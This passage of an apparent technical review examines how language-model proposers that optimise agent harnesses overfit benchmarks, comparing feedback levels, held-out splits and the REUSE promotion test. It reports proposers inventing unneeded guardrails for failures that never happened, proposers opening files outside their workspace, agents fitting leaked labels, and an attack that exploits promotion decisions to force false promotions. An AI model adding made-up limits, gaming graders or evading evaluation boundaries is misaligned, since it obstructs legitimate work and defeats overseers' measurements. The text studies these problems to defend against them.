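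Lee and colleagues' Terminal-Bench result is weaker evidence because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, the new harness scored 76.4% and the harness it started from scored 74.7%, a difference of between one and two tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune their harnesses on it. They checked the code by hand and with automated searches for text copied from particular tasks. These checks would catch a stored answer but not a harness that won because it suited these 89 tasks, although the winning change looks general.

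### One failed question at four levels of disclosure

Suppose question 57 in the company's selection set asks how tightly to fasten a pump's cover bolts after replacing the gasket. The reference answer is a torque of 35 newton metres (Nm), but the agent answered 50 Nm, the manual's value for first assembly. The evaluator could report this failure in four ways.

| Level | What the proposer reads | How it could use this |
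|---|---|---|
| Score | "150 of 200 correct" | Keep changes that raise the total |
| Pass or fail | "Question 57: fail" | Check whether a later candidate fixes question 57 |
| Diagnosis | "Question 57: the agent used a value for the wrong procedure" | Make the agent check which procedure a table covers |
| Trace with the reference answer | The question, the pages opened, the agent's 50 Nm and the correct 35 Nm | Find the exact mistake, or write "35 Nm" into the prompt |

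A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A total score on 200 questions has 201 possible values, so it conveys at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. A pass-or-fail result for each question conveys up to 200 bits. A trace is so long that its length sets no useful limit on how much information it can convey.

A trace without the reference answer reveals more than a diagnosis but less than a trace that includes the answer. *HERO* (2026) takes this approach in adapting Meta-Harness to database and programming tasks, with GPT-5 as the proposer. The candidate harnesses may use read-only diagnostic tools, but the evaluation examples and reference labels are inaccessible during the search.

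### How a diagnosis can give away the answer

A language model usually writes the diagnosis of a failure, and the easiest way to make it accurate is to give the model the answer key.

The model might then write, "The correct torque is 30% lower than the agent's answer." If the proposer has access to the agent's answer of 50 Nm, it can calculate that the correct answer is 35 Nm. A filter that searches diagnoses for the number 35 would miss this. Such leaks can be accidental, because the details that make a diagnosis helpful also narrow down the answer. People made a similar mistake in the datasheet study described earlier, when they paraphrased answers into the task descriptions.

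A model without access to the answer key can't copy from it, but it must diagnose failures from the transcript alone and will sometimes be wrong. A capable model may also solve the question itself and include its own answer in the diagnosis.

A safer method is to let the writer choose only from a fixed list of failure types, such as "wrong procedure", "missing unit" or "stopped searching too early". The evaluator sends the proposer the type and no other text. With 20 types, each label conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. For 50 failures, the limit is

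50 × log₂ 20 ≈ 216 bits

This assumes that the proposer already knows which questions failed. Telling it which 50 of the 200 failed adds at most about 158 bits. If the evaluator reports only the number of failures of each type, the limit falls to about 55 bits, and the proposer can't link any label to a particular question.

The designer must write the list before the run and without looking at the selection questions. A type called "used first-assembly torque after a gasket change" would by itself reveal a good deal about question 57.

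The limit protects questions with many possible answers better than those with only a few. A single label can't identify one whole number among 1,000 equally likely values, because that takes about 10 bits. Identifying the correct one of four options takes only two, so a label such as "chose the option just before the correct one" would give the answer away. The limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred candidates with 50 failures each could produce 21,600 bits.

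A fixed list also doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting. The coin-flip attack on leaderboards needs only total scores, and 28 total scores contain about as many bits as the 50 labels. The list helps mainly by stopping a helpful writer from putting an answer into a sentence.

### Proposers that read less

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposer that writes harnesses for open-ended problems, such as packing circles into a square or speeding up code for graphics processors. Each round, the proposer reads a newly rebuilt digest of fixed size. The digest contains the best harness and solution so far, shortened if necessary, the starting score, the current best score and whether the search has stalled. It leaves out the history of earlier candidates.

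Ma and colleagues give three reasons for this, none of which is secrecy. A growing history costs more to process, and models use long inputs poorly. If the history changed from round to round, it would also be harder to tell whether a harness scored well because of the proposer or because of what the proposer had read. They protect the evaluator separately, by keeping its code and any reference solutions away from the tools the proposer writes.

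The proposer gets information from training as well as from the digest it reads. After each round, the system trains it to make high-scoring harnesses more likely, so its weights retain information about scores that the digest omits.

Ma and colleagues found that a proposer trained on scores did better on two mathematics problems than an untrained one that instead had another model analyse the earlier rounds. After 128 runs, the trained proposer had reached 1.00 and 0.90 on a normalised scale, and the untrained one 0.34 and 0.41. But these problems have no hidden answers to memorise. A better score at packing circles means a better packing, so the result doesn't show what would happen on a benchmark with a limited set of questions.

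*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts with even less feedback and adds more later. Its agent edits the code that trains a machine-learning model, and at first it receives only the change in one overall score after each edit. When progress slows, the system adds measurements of two behaviours that tend to conflict. For example, an image classifier should be accurate on familiar images but less confident on unfamiliar ones, and improving one behaviour can harm the other.

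With these measurements, the share of edits that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. When Xu and colleagues added the measurements from the beginning on one model, the agent concentrated on a narrower set of ideas than it did with the single score. For a model of fluid flow, the final error was about 10% lower than with the single score in one search, but less than 1% lower in two others.

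A few averages of this kind can give a proposer useful information about why a score changed without identifying any question. They are still calculated from the underlying data, so a proposer could overfit to them as it could to any other score.

In *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the proposer improves a program that writes benchmark questions, aiming for questions that are hard and that separate strong models from weak ones. It is instructed to read round summaries, score distributions and failure analyses instead of the tested models' raw answers. This is meant to keep the optimisation separate from individual results.

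That separation may not be very strong. In the main description, the proposer inspects uncompressed files and execution traces, and a single agent with command-line access runs the whole process. The rule also hides the tested models' answers, not the answer key, so it is an example of how to write feedback without raw answers but provides no evidence that such feedback keeps a key secret.

### How much failure traces add

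If a harness improves after its proposer reads about failures, the improvement might have come from trying many versions and keeping the best. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, tried to separate the effect of reading from the effect of selection. A large model wrote notes for a smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights stayed fixed. In one version of the loop, the large model read records of the small model's attempts. In the other, a fixed sentence replaced those records, but the large model still received development scores and the loop still kept the better notes.

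They tested the notes on 2,997 unseen customer-service decisions, such as whether to change an address or ask the customer first.

| Notes given to the small model | Decisions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Written without seeing its attempts | 76.8% |
| Written after reading its attempts | 80.9% |

Reading the attempts added 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 5.7. About 60% of the total gain came without them, all of it from the one task whose rule was in the writer's task description. Both writers had been told the rules that the small model was supposed to follow, so the experiment tested whether failures help a writer explain a known rule rather than discover one.

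The benefit did not clearly carry over to full conversations. The small model completed 82.9% of them without notes and 81.6% with the notes based on its failures, and the uncertainty allows for a change of several points in either direction. The notes did correct one mistake they targeted. The model changed the items in an order before changing the address in six conversations without the notes and in none with them.

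These results favour traces much less than those in *Meta-Harness* do, but the experiments differ. Lee and colleagues' proposer could rewrite a whole program, while Mitra and Saluja's writer could only add notes to a prompt. Mitra and Saluja also measured the benefit on unseen decisions, where gains from fitting only the search questions would not appear.

In a second test, on using software tools, none of the eight lessons written from failures passed the screening. One lesson written without using failures passed with an estimated gain of 4.9 points, but showed no gain on new tasks. A short note stating only that the model could call the available functions raised the score by 4.5 points. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that some of the gain from learned notes may come from adding any note at all.

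Many of the responses marked as failures in this test may have been correct. Reviewers judged 146 of the 240 test items defective, nearly always because the grader could mark a correct response wrong. A proposer reading about these failures would learn to satisfy a faulty grader. Mitra and Saluja also cite a study which found that showing a learner the grader's success criteria can produce gains in satisfying the grader rather than in doing the task. A detailed diagnosis might have the same effect by revealing what the grader accepts.

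They also mention a simpler danger, which is that a system may learn from the test tasks themselves. ALTK-Evolve's developers reported a large gain on 40 held-out customer-service tasks after the system learned from an agent's traces. According to a bug report they have since closed, it collected traces from the test tasks by default.

### Repairs for failures that never happened

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what a proposer does when there is nothing to fix. The researchers showed proposers records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and labelled as legal. Each proposer could switch on any of four additions to the harness. One addition blocked "special-rule violations", which never occurred in these games.

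When the games had no notable pattern, none of the 60 runs switched on that block. When some games happened to use the same square twice, 15 of 60 did. The proposers claimed that the repeated moves probably broke a rule, although the game had no such rule. The rate depends heavily on the model, since glm-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases and two of the five models never switched it on.

The invented failures appeared only when three things were true:

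- The pattern resembled a real rule from other board games. Three other patterns, such as moves in the same column, produced no invented failures in 180 runs.
- Nothing in the records said that the list of rules was complete. One sentence saying so reduced the cases from 15 to zero.
- The instructions assumed that there were failures to remove. A neutral request for whatever the games justified also reduced the cases to zero.

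The proposers could already see that every move was legal, so more detailed feedback would not have solved this problem. A complete list of failure types might help, especially if it included "no failure". Wang and colleagues didn't test such a list, but their sentence about the rules did something similar.

They also tested what happens to an invented repair in a loop that adds changes and never removes them. When the loop accepted any change that didn't lower the score, the number of runs with the unnecessary block rose from 1 of 60 after one round to 11 of 60 after four, even with neutral instructions and a perfect score displayed. Requiring a higher score reduced the number to two, and in both runs the block was accepted because the proposer had combined it with real repairs.

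A third rule required the proposer to name a game in which the change fixed a failure, and the evaluator checked that the failure was real. Under this rule, none of the 60 runs acquired the block, and all of them still adopted the two repairs the games needed. A loop with a hidden key could use the same rule, since the evaluator can check the claim on its own machine and return only yes or no.

The invented block did no harm in this experiment because there was nothing for it to stop. Many such blocks would slow down a working agent, and some might eventually stop something legitimate. Real evaluations also give proposers more chances to find patterns in noise. Mitra and Saluja report that when agents repeated the same customer-service tasks four times under identical conditions, 33% to 55% of the tasks passed on some attempts and failed on others. A proposer that reads one failed attempt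 could easily invent a cause for a failure that happened by chance.

### Choosing how much to reveal

Like Lee and colleagues, Shah and Kathrotia favour full traces, but they want the proposer to compare many runs before changing anything. A failure that recurs while the model's reasoning is sound suggests a fault in the harness. If the tools worked and every retry still failed on the subject matter, they advise leaving the harness alone. They also require read-only grading code outside the agent's environment and a check that each change doesn't lower the score on separate validation questions.

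Lee and colleagues add that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, because a person can see a list of stored answers or a rule for one question. This is true of crude cases, but it is less reassuring for the research agents described earlier, which fitted a model to leaked labels and submitted only its coefficients. Traces can also teach a proposer shortcuts that work on unseen questions and so pass a held-out test, as in the case of CHASE.

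REUSE is at the other extreme, telling the proposer only what was promoted. Ma and colleagues also favour brief feedback, though because of cost and training. Xu and colleagues would start with a single score and add detail once progress slows.

A designer can combine the two approaches by giving the proposer details about the search set but not the selection set. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) does this with 427 short programming tasks, using 85 for the search, 85 for selection and 257 for the final test. The proposer receives no transcripts or failures from the selection tasks.

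The disadvantage of splitting a benchmark is that each set has fewer questions. If Lee and colleagues had split Terminal-Bench in half, each half would have had about 45 tasks. For an agent that succeeds on 75% of such tasks, the score from a single run would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, nearly four times the 1.7-point lead they reported.

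## Choosing the winner on questions the search never used

The winner's selection score tends to overstate its ability, even when the selection questions are hidden from the proposer. Luck usually contributes to a winning score, as it did for the company's candidate C, and a short calculation gives the size of the bias.

### The best of twenty equal candidates

Suppose a loop tests 20 candidates on 100 questions, and each candidate would get 50% of all such questions right. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about

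50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

The winner gets 50% on new questions. This bias doesn't require cheating or adaptation, and it would appear even if the proposer wrote all 20 candidates before seeing any score. Sun and colleagues call it within-round selection, to distinguish it from errors that build up over repeated tests and from adaptation to earlier results.

| Equal candidates, all truly at 50% | Winner's score on 100 questions | On 400 questions | On 2,500 questions |
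|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 20 | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% | 53% |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the bias, while adding candidates increases it slowly. The bias is smaller when the candidates are similar, because they tend to be lucky on the same questions.

Real candidates also differ in ability, so choosing by score is still worthwhile. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, the top scorer of 20 candidates on 100 questions will score about 63% and have a true score of about 57%, so about half of its lead over the average is real.

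### When search and test tasks are separate

Loops that improve harnesses are often given their final score on the same tasks they searched, so the score includes this bias and any fitting to those tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much of the gain remains on other tasks. They used the existing method Agentic Harness Engineering, in which a language model reads reports on an agent's failures and rewrites the harness. They switched off the part that looks up harnesses already tuned for the benchmark. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

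| Tasks, averaged over three models | Original harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 89 for search and final score | 67.6% | 69.7% | +2.1 |
| 45 for search, 10 for selection, 34 for the final score | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

On the separate test tasks, scores rose 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4 and fell 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Doubling the budget for Opus left its score 0.3 points below that of the original harness.

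Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, but these numbers don't establish that. With 34 test tasks and two runs, a real gain of two points could easily go undetected, and the two-point gain on the search tasks may be noise. The selection step also used only ten tasks, so one extra success raised a harness's score by ten points, and the choice among the evolved harnesses was close to random.

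A milder explanation is that the edits were general advice that made little difference, which would also produce a flat result. The paper's description of the edits suggests this. The evolved harness mostly gained advice such as producing the required files early and copying fragile data before changing it. Memorised fixes were typical of another method in the paper, which rewrites the harness for one task at a time.

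Another of their comparisons is less favorable to the method. Five rounds of evolution use five attempts at each task, so they also gave the original harness five attempts. It solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for the evolving harness. Repeated attempts don't make the agent better for a user, who has no hidden tests to identify the successful one, but they can explain a higher score when an evaluation credits the best of several.

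Rewriting the harness helped much more in games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own tools, skills and notes. The model adapted the harness to each game and was scored on that same game, so the result measures learning within a task and doesn't show that the harness would help with a new one.

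### A fixed target and a trusted boundary

Large gains on unseen questions are possible when the starting harness is poor. Ursekar and colleagues designed HarnessOpt-Bench to compare language models as proposers, so each of its four tasks fixes the target model (the model inside the harness), the environment and the grader. The proposer can change only the harness, which starts as a deliberately simple Python program.

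The proposer works in a sandbox with the harness, the search questions and the results it may see. The test questions, the credentials for calling models and the code that enforces the budget stay outside it. A gateway controls every model call, much like the proxy in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Candidates run in separate sandboxes without special privileges. These restrictions don't rely on the proposer following instructions.

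The budget limits selection bias as well as cost. It allows four passes through the selection set, enough to compare about four candidates on every question. Even so, the top scorer among four equally good candidates on 66 questions would appear about six points better than it is. The limit on passes mattered much more than the limit on evaluation requests. The median proposer used 82% of its question allowance in only eight requests.

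The system saves each candidate as a Git commit, a version of the code that can't change afterwards, so an auditor can see exactly what the proposer submitted and go back to versions it rejected. In one configuration, the proposer made seven edits and then submitted the original harness, and a record of the final version alone would not show those edits.

Ursekar and colleagues scored 111 runs. They measured the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that each proposer closed on the test questions, averaging three attempts per question. Converting the best average gains back into ordinary scores gives these results:

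| Task | Search / selection / test questions | Starting score | Best optimised score | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (document questions) | 49 / 98 / 99 | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 33 / 66 / 66 | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 17 / 36 / 36 | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 33 / 66 / 66 | 0% | 49% | 51% |

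Claude Opus 5 produced the best result on the first three tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did on GAIA, where the starting program didn't work. GPT-5.6 Terra's gains on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench were too small to distinguish from noise. Most configurations were run twice, which is enough to group the proposers into broad tiers but not to rank them all.

The gains are large, but on three tasks the best proposer only roughly matched an off-the-shelf harness that nobody had tuned for the task, and on Terminal-Bench it fell well short of one (last column). Much of the improvement may therefore come from rediscovering ordinary engineering. This also helps explain Wang and colleagues' flat result on nearly the same command-line tasks. Their models already solved about two thirds of the tasks with a minimal harness, so a better harness could add less.

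In most runs, the submitted candidate's test score was lower than the best selection score the proposer had seen. Ursekar and colleagues don't attribute this entirely to overfitting, because the test questions may be harder than the selection questions. Scoring the starting harness on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

### What remains in a validation score

Many loops use only two sets of questions: a validation set for both search and selection, and a held-out set for the final score. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this compromise in *VHarness-SRSI*, using harnesses that answer questions about videos. Their baseline follows *Meta-Harness* and lets the proposer, Claude Opus 5, examine the validation videos, questions and traces.

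The evaluator runs every candidate once on the full validation set. After the last round, it scores the leading candidates and the starting harnesses once on the held-out questions and stores those results outside the proposer's workspace. The loop deploys the candidate with the highest validation score regardless of the held-out results, so scoring several candidates on the held-out set doesn't turn it into another selection set.

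One run tested 150 candidates on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos:

| | 450 validation questions | 2,250 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 66.2% | 63.4% |
| Winner | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| Gain | 8.5 points | 5.0 points |

The winner scored 6.3 points higher on validation than on the held-out questions. The starting harness, which people wrote without seeing the validation data, had a gap of 2.8 points, so the validation questions were probably a little easier. The other 3.5 points roughly measure how much selection and fitting added to the gap.

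Lin and colleagues separate these effects by writing the validation score of harness H as

V(H) = μ(H) + S(H) + e(H)

Here μ is a candidate's accuracy on new questions, S is the benefit of fitting these particular questions, and e is luck. The current champion won partly by luck, so its e is positive on average and every newcomer has to beat an inflated score. They estimate this inflation at about one point in early rounds, and it makes the loop reject some real improvements. Of the rejected candidates that they also scored on held-out questions, 37% beat the champion there.

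Rerunning the winning design on the same questions wouldn't remove the advantage it got from luck. The video model gives nearly the same answers each time, so the luck comes from which questions are in the set. Repeated runs help more with agents whose results vary, but they still can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

To measure the fitting, Lin and colleagues ran 27 searches on another video benchmark, LongVideoBench, with three levels of feedback. They estimated how much of the variation in candidates' validation scores came from real differences, from fitting and from noise.

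| What the proposer saw | Real differences | Fitting | Noise | Average validation score minus held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters, results and counts of actions | 54% | 31% | 16% | 2.0 points |
| Also question text and traces | 35% | 51% | 14% | 2.9 points |
| Also video frames | 30% | 56% | 14% | 3.2 points |

With the least feedback, a candidate one point ahead on validation was on average 0.54 points ahead on held-out questions, compared with 0.30 points with the most feedback. The winners' held-out accuracy was 66.5% with the least feedback and 65.7% with the most, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra detail therefore made the validation score less trustworthy without producing a better harness, which tempers Lee and colleagues' result in favour of full traces.

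The improved system, VHarness-SRSI, hides the content of the validation questions from the proposer. It also develops parts of the harness separately before combining them, so that each decision is based on more evidence. Across four benchmarks, it raised the average held-out score from 54.8 to 58.2 and reduced the average gap between validation and held-out scores from 4.95 points to 3.08. About half of the held-out gain remained when the new harnesses could use no more video frames than the old ones.

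The remaining gap isn't surprising, because the proposer still learns which validation questions each candidate got right, and the loop still picks the highest-scoring candidate.

Storing held-out results outside the workspace protects them only if the proposer can't open files there. Lin and colleagues excluded two runs of the baseline system because the proposer had opened files outside the workspace. HarnessOpt-Bench offers stronger protection by keeping the test data out of the proposer's sandbox.

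Most of the benchmarks had validation and held-out questions about the same videos. The conclusions held on videos that weren't in the validation set, but splitting by video from the start would avoid the overlap. Even then, the two sets can share a format that lets the same trick work on both, as happened with CHASE.

### The argument from short descriptions

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) are more optimistic in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They argue that successful machine-learning strategies are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, and that such a short description can't contain much information about the chance features of a validation set.

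Suppose one agent, the explorer, uses a validation set to find a good way to train a model. It passes on a message of at most B tokens, and a fresh agent trains a model using only that message and the training data. For any one message, the fresh agent's model doesn't depend on the validation set, so its validation score is an honest sample of its true performance. The explorer can choose a message that happens to do well, but it has only a finite number to choose from. Allowing for all of them gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

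|validation score − true score| ≤ √( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, n is the number of validation examples and scores run from 0 to 1.

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, the bound is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 200 examples it is 98 points, so it rules out almost nothing. The bound is loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats every string of tokens as a possible message, while real messages use a much smaller set of technical shorthand.

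Limiting what the explorer learns gives a tighter bound. In a stricter version of the Ladder, the explorer is told only whether each model beat the best so far. If it submits 50 models and seven set a new best, the replies up to the seventh new best can take only about 14 million forms. With 5,000 examples, the seventh model's validation score is then within 4.7 points of its true score, with 95% confidence for all seven together. With 200 examples, the margin is 23.5 points.

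The experiments are more impressive than these bounds. Claude Opus agents worked on eight datasets covering tables, images, text and other kinds of model training. Fresh agents given 32-token prompts reproduced most of the explorers' performance. One strategy for training a language model still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight, when the prompt lost details such as the batch size. Explorers that received one-bit feedback did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

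Bertran and colleagues also tested whether the method would expose real overfitting. They gave explorers direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than that on separate data. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. The test identified all the overfitted checkpoints and correctly cleared 91% of those that were not overfitted.

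This is good evidence that ordinary searches for training recipes don't overfit badly on large validation sets. It is much weaker evidence for small ones, because even a short message can identify a candidate that scored well by luck. Naming the best of 20 candidates takes only 4.3 bits, less than a single token can carry, yet that choice adds nine points to the winner's apparent score on 100 questions and about 1.3 on 5,000. All the validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 examples, while Lin and colleagues found substantial fitting with 446 to 1,003.

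A harness can also be much harder to compress than a training recipe. It may contain hundreds of lines of rules, including some that suit only a few questions. A designer could use the reproduction test to look for such rules by giving a fresh agent a short description of the winning harness and checking whether the gain remains. A failure wouldn't prove overfitting, since a good harness may depend on details that don't fit in 32 tokens.

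### Dividing a small benchmark

The company in the running example divided its 500 questions into 100 for search, 200 for selection and 200 for the final test, the same proportions as in HarnessOpt-Bench. Lin and colleagues used only one sixth of Video-MME for validation, partly because every candidate has to run on the whole validation set. Keeping the rest for the final score also made that score more precise.

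The table shows what the company would gain or lose by dividing its 400 hidden questions differently. It assumes that the loop tests 20 candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points around the original system's 50%. It also assumes that the original and the winner get different results on a quarter of the test questions.

| Selection questions | Test questions | Winner's expected true gain | Expected overstatement in its selection score | Standard error of the measured gain on the test |
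|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 2.2 points | 12.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 300 | 2.9 points | 8.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 200 | 200 | 3.6 points | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 300 | 100 | 4.0 points | 3.7 points | 5.0 points |

Putting more of the held-out questions in the selection set helps the company pick a better agent, but leaves fewer for measuring that agent's performance precisely. An even split is a reasonable default. The company might favour the test set if it has to justify an expensive replacement, or the selection set if it mainly wants the best available agent.

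None of these divisions is likely to provide firm proof of improvement, because there are too few questions to divide. The company's sealed test showed a gain of eight questions out of 200, or four points, which is only slightly more than one standard error. Under the same assumptions, a four-point gain would need about 625 test questions to reach two standard errors.

Testing fewer candidates is often an easier way to reduce the bias than adding selection questions. If the candidates are equally good, cutting their number from 20 to five reduces the inflation in the winner's score by as much as using 2.6 times as many selection questions. The proposer can use the search set to discard weak ideas before they reach the selection set. Twenty carefully chosen search questions may be enough to diagnose common failures, though far too few to rank similar candidates.

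For a benchmark as small as Terminal-Bench, a separate selection set may not be worth having. The designer could use 17 tasks for search, choose one finalist from those results, and compare it once with the original on the other 72. The designer then couldn't use unseen tasks to pick the best of many candidates, but ten selection tasks are too few to do that reliably anyway. The final comparison would also have twice as many tasks as HarnessOpt-Bench's 36.

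## REUSE, which tells the proposer only what was promoted

A loop that runs for hundreds of rounds has to reuse its selection questions, because few designers can write a fresh set for every round. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues published REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), a method that allows this while limiting the risk of a mistaken promotion. The designer picks an overall error level for the run. If that level is 5% and two assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement, meaning that the new system would also do better on fresh questions of the same kind.

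Under REUSE, the proposer learns only one thing from the selection set, which is the winning candidate. The method also needs far more questions than most agent benchmarks have.

### Three sources of false promotion

A false promotion replaces the current system with one that is no better. Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to within-round selection, repeated testing and adaptive dependence.

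Within-round selection is the problem in the best-of-twenty calculation, where the top-scoring candidate wins partly by luck. Repeated testing accumulates a small risk of error from each round. If a test wrongly passes a useless candidate 5% of the time, 20 independent tests of useless candidates have a 64% chance of passing at least one. Both problems would occur even with fresh questions in every round. The standard correction is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

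Adaptive dependence causes adaptive overfitting, and it occurs only when the loop reuses its questions. The standard correction doesn't cover this dependence because it assumes that the questions weren't used to design the candidate under test.

### What the proposer may know

The first assumption is that the selection set is independent of everything that shapes the search at the start: the starting system, the development data and the proposer's random choices. The second is that the selection set influences the search only through promotion decisions.

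Within these limits, the proposer can use any language model and see anything about its search questions, including transcripts and answers, but it can't see a selection score or how close a losing candidate came to winning. This rule is stricter than the Ladder, which shows a new score after each clear improvement.

### Testing one candidate

REUSE runs the candidate and the current system on the same selection questions and counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose there are 18 such questions and the candidate wins 14 of them. If the candidate were no better than the current system, it would have at most an even chance of winning each one. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 coin flips is about 1.5%.

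This is a paired sign test, and its p-value is

π = P( Bin(M, 1/2) ≥ n₊ )

Here M is the number of questions on which the two systems differ, n₊ is the number of those the candidate wins, and Bin(M, 1/2) is the number of heads in M fair coin flips. A candidate passes if π is below a limit that depends on the stage of the run. If several candidates pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest lead.

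### Counting every possible history

If each round has two candidates, round one has three possible outcomes, and the proposer may write a different pair after each. Round two therefore has up to six possible candidates, of which only two will appear.

In principle, the designer could find all six without opening the selection set by fixing the proposer's random choices and giving it each possible decision in turn. None of the six depends on the selection questions, so an ordinary test is valid for each. The remaining problem is running several tests at once, and statisticians have standard ways to correct for that.

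With K candidates a round, the number of possible histories with p promotions before round t is C(t−1, p) × K^p. The first factor counts the ways to choose the rounds with promotions, and the second counts the possible winners in those rounds. REUSE gives each comparison an error budget of

δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where α is the overall error level. The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The factors t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) divide the overall budget among rounds and numbers of promotions.

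Take an overall error level of 0.05, eight candidates a round, and round 10 after two promotions. The two promotions could have come in 36 pairs of rounds, with 64 combinations of winners, which makes 2,304 histories. Each leads to eight candidates, or 18,432 possible comparisons. The budget for each is

δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512) ≈ 2.06 × 10⁻⁹

or about 2 in a billion.

The guarantee follows from the union bound, under which the chance of at least one error among many tests is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the tests are closely related. The 18,432 comparisons together have a budget of 0.05/(110 × 12), or about 0.004%. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the budgets for all rounds and all numbers of promotions together never exceed 0.05. The real run follows only one of the possible histories, so if no test in any history gives a false pass, none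 in the real run does.

Telling the proposer only the decision keeps the number of possible outcomes small. With eight candidates, a round has only nine possible decisions. If the proposer also saw each candidate's total score on 200 questions, a round could have more than 10^18 outcomes.

Sun and colleagues show, with an attack on an idealised scoring model, that promotion decisions alone can leak enough information to cause a false promotion. The proposer makes a series of small, real improvements and adds a random quirk to each. When the loop promotes a candidate, that candidate's quirk probably suited the selection questions. The proposer then combines the successful quirks in a candidate with no real improvement, much as the coin-flip attack combines lists of guesses. For a large class of promotion rules, a rule can stop this attack only by becoming stricter with each promotion, at about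 the same rate as REUSE does.

### Gains too small to detect

In the experiments, REUSE spends half of each comparison's budget on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is then about

Δ_min ≈ √( 2d ln(2/δ) / n )

where n is the number of selection questions and d is the share on which the two systems differ. With the budget from round 10 and systems that differ on 10% of questions, this is 4.5 percentage points for 2,000 questions and 2.0 points for 10,000.

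For a benchmark of 200 questions, the formula gives 14.4 points, but a candidate that differs on 10% of the questions can gain at most 10. Even if it won all 20 of those questions, its p-value would be about one in a million, roughly 900 times too high. To pass, it would have to differ on at least 30 questions and win them all.

Agents often differ on more than 10% of questions. The table assumes that the candidate and the current system differ on 50 of the 200.

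| Stage of the run | Candidates tested per round | Wins needed out of 50 | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1 | 35 | 10 points |
| Fourth test, after three promotions | 1 | 39 | 14 points |
| Tenth test, after two promotions | 1 | 43 | 18 points |
| Tenth test, after two promotions | 8 | 46 | 21 points |

The company in the running example would have promoted nothing. Candidate A led the original agent by four points on the selection set, and even C led it by only seven. The company would need about 6,500 selection questions to detect a real four-point gain in round 10 with eight candidates.

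The table also shows two ways a designer can make better use of a small set. Using the search questions to choose one candidate before each test removes every factor of K from the budget. Testing only when the proposer has something promising keeps the test number low.

### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset from 1998 that describes patches of forest. The task is to predict whether a patch has a particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, the proposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suggested up to eight changes to the settings of a program that trains a classifier. The researchers ran every method 30 times with a selection set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000. They estimated true gains on 50,000 other examples that no method used.

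| Promotion rule | True gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions | True gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points | 71 of 426 |
| Best of eight, building on any of the top four so far ("Elite") | 6.72 | 89 of 429 | 6.85 | 59 of 410 |
| Test at the 5% level for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 candidates | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
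| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

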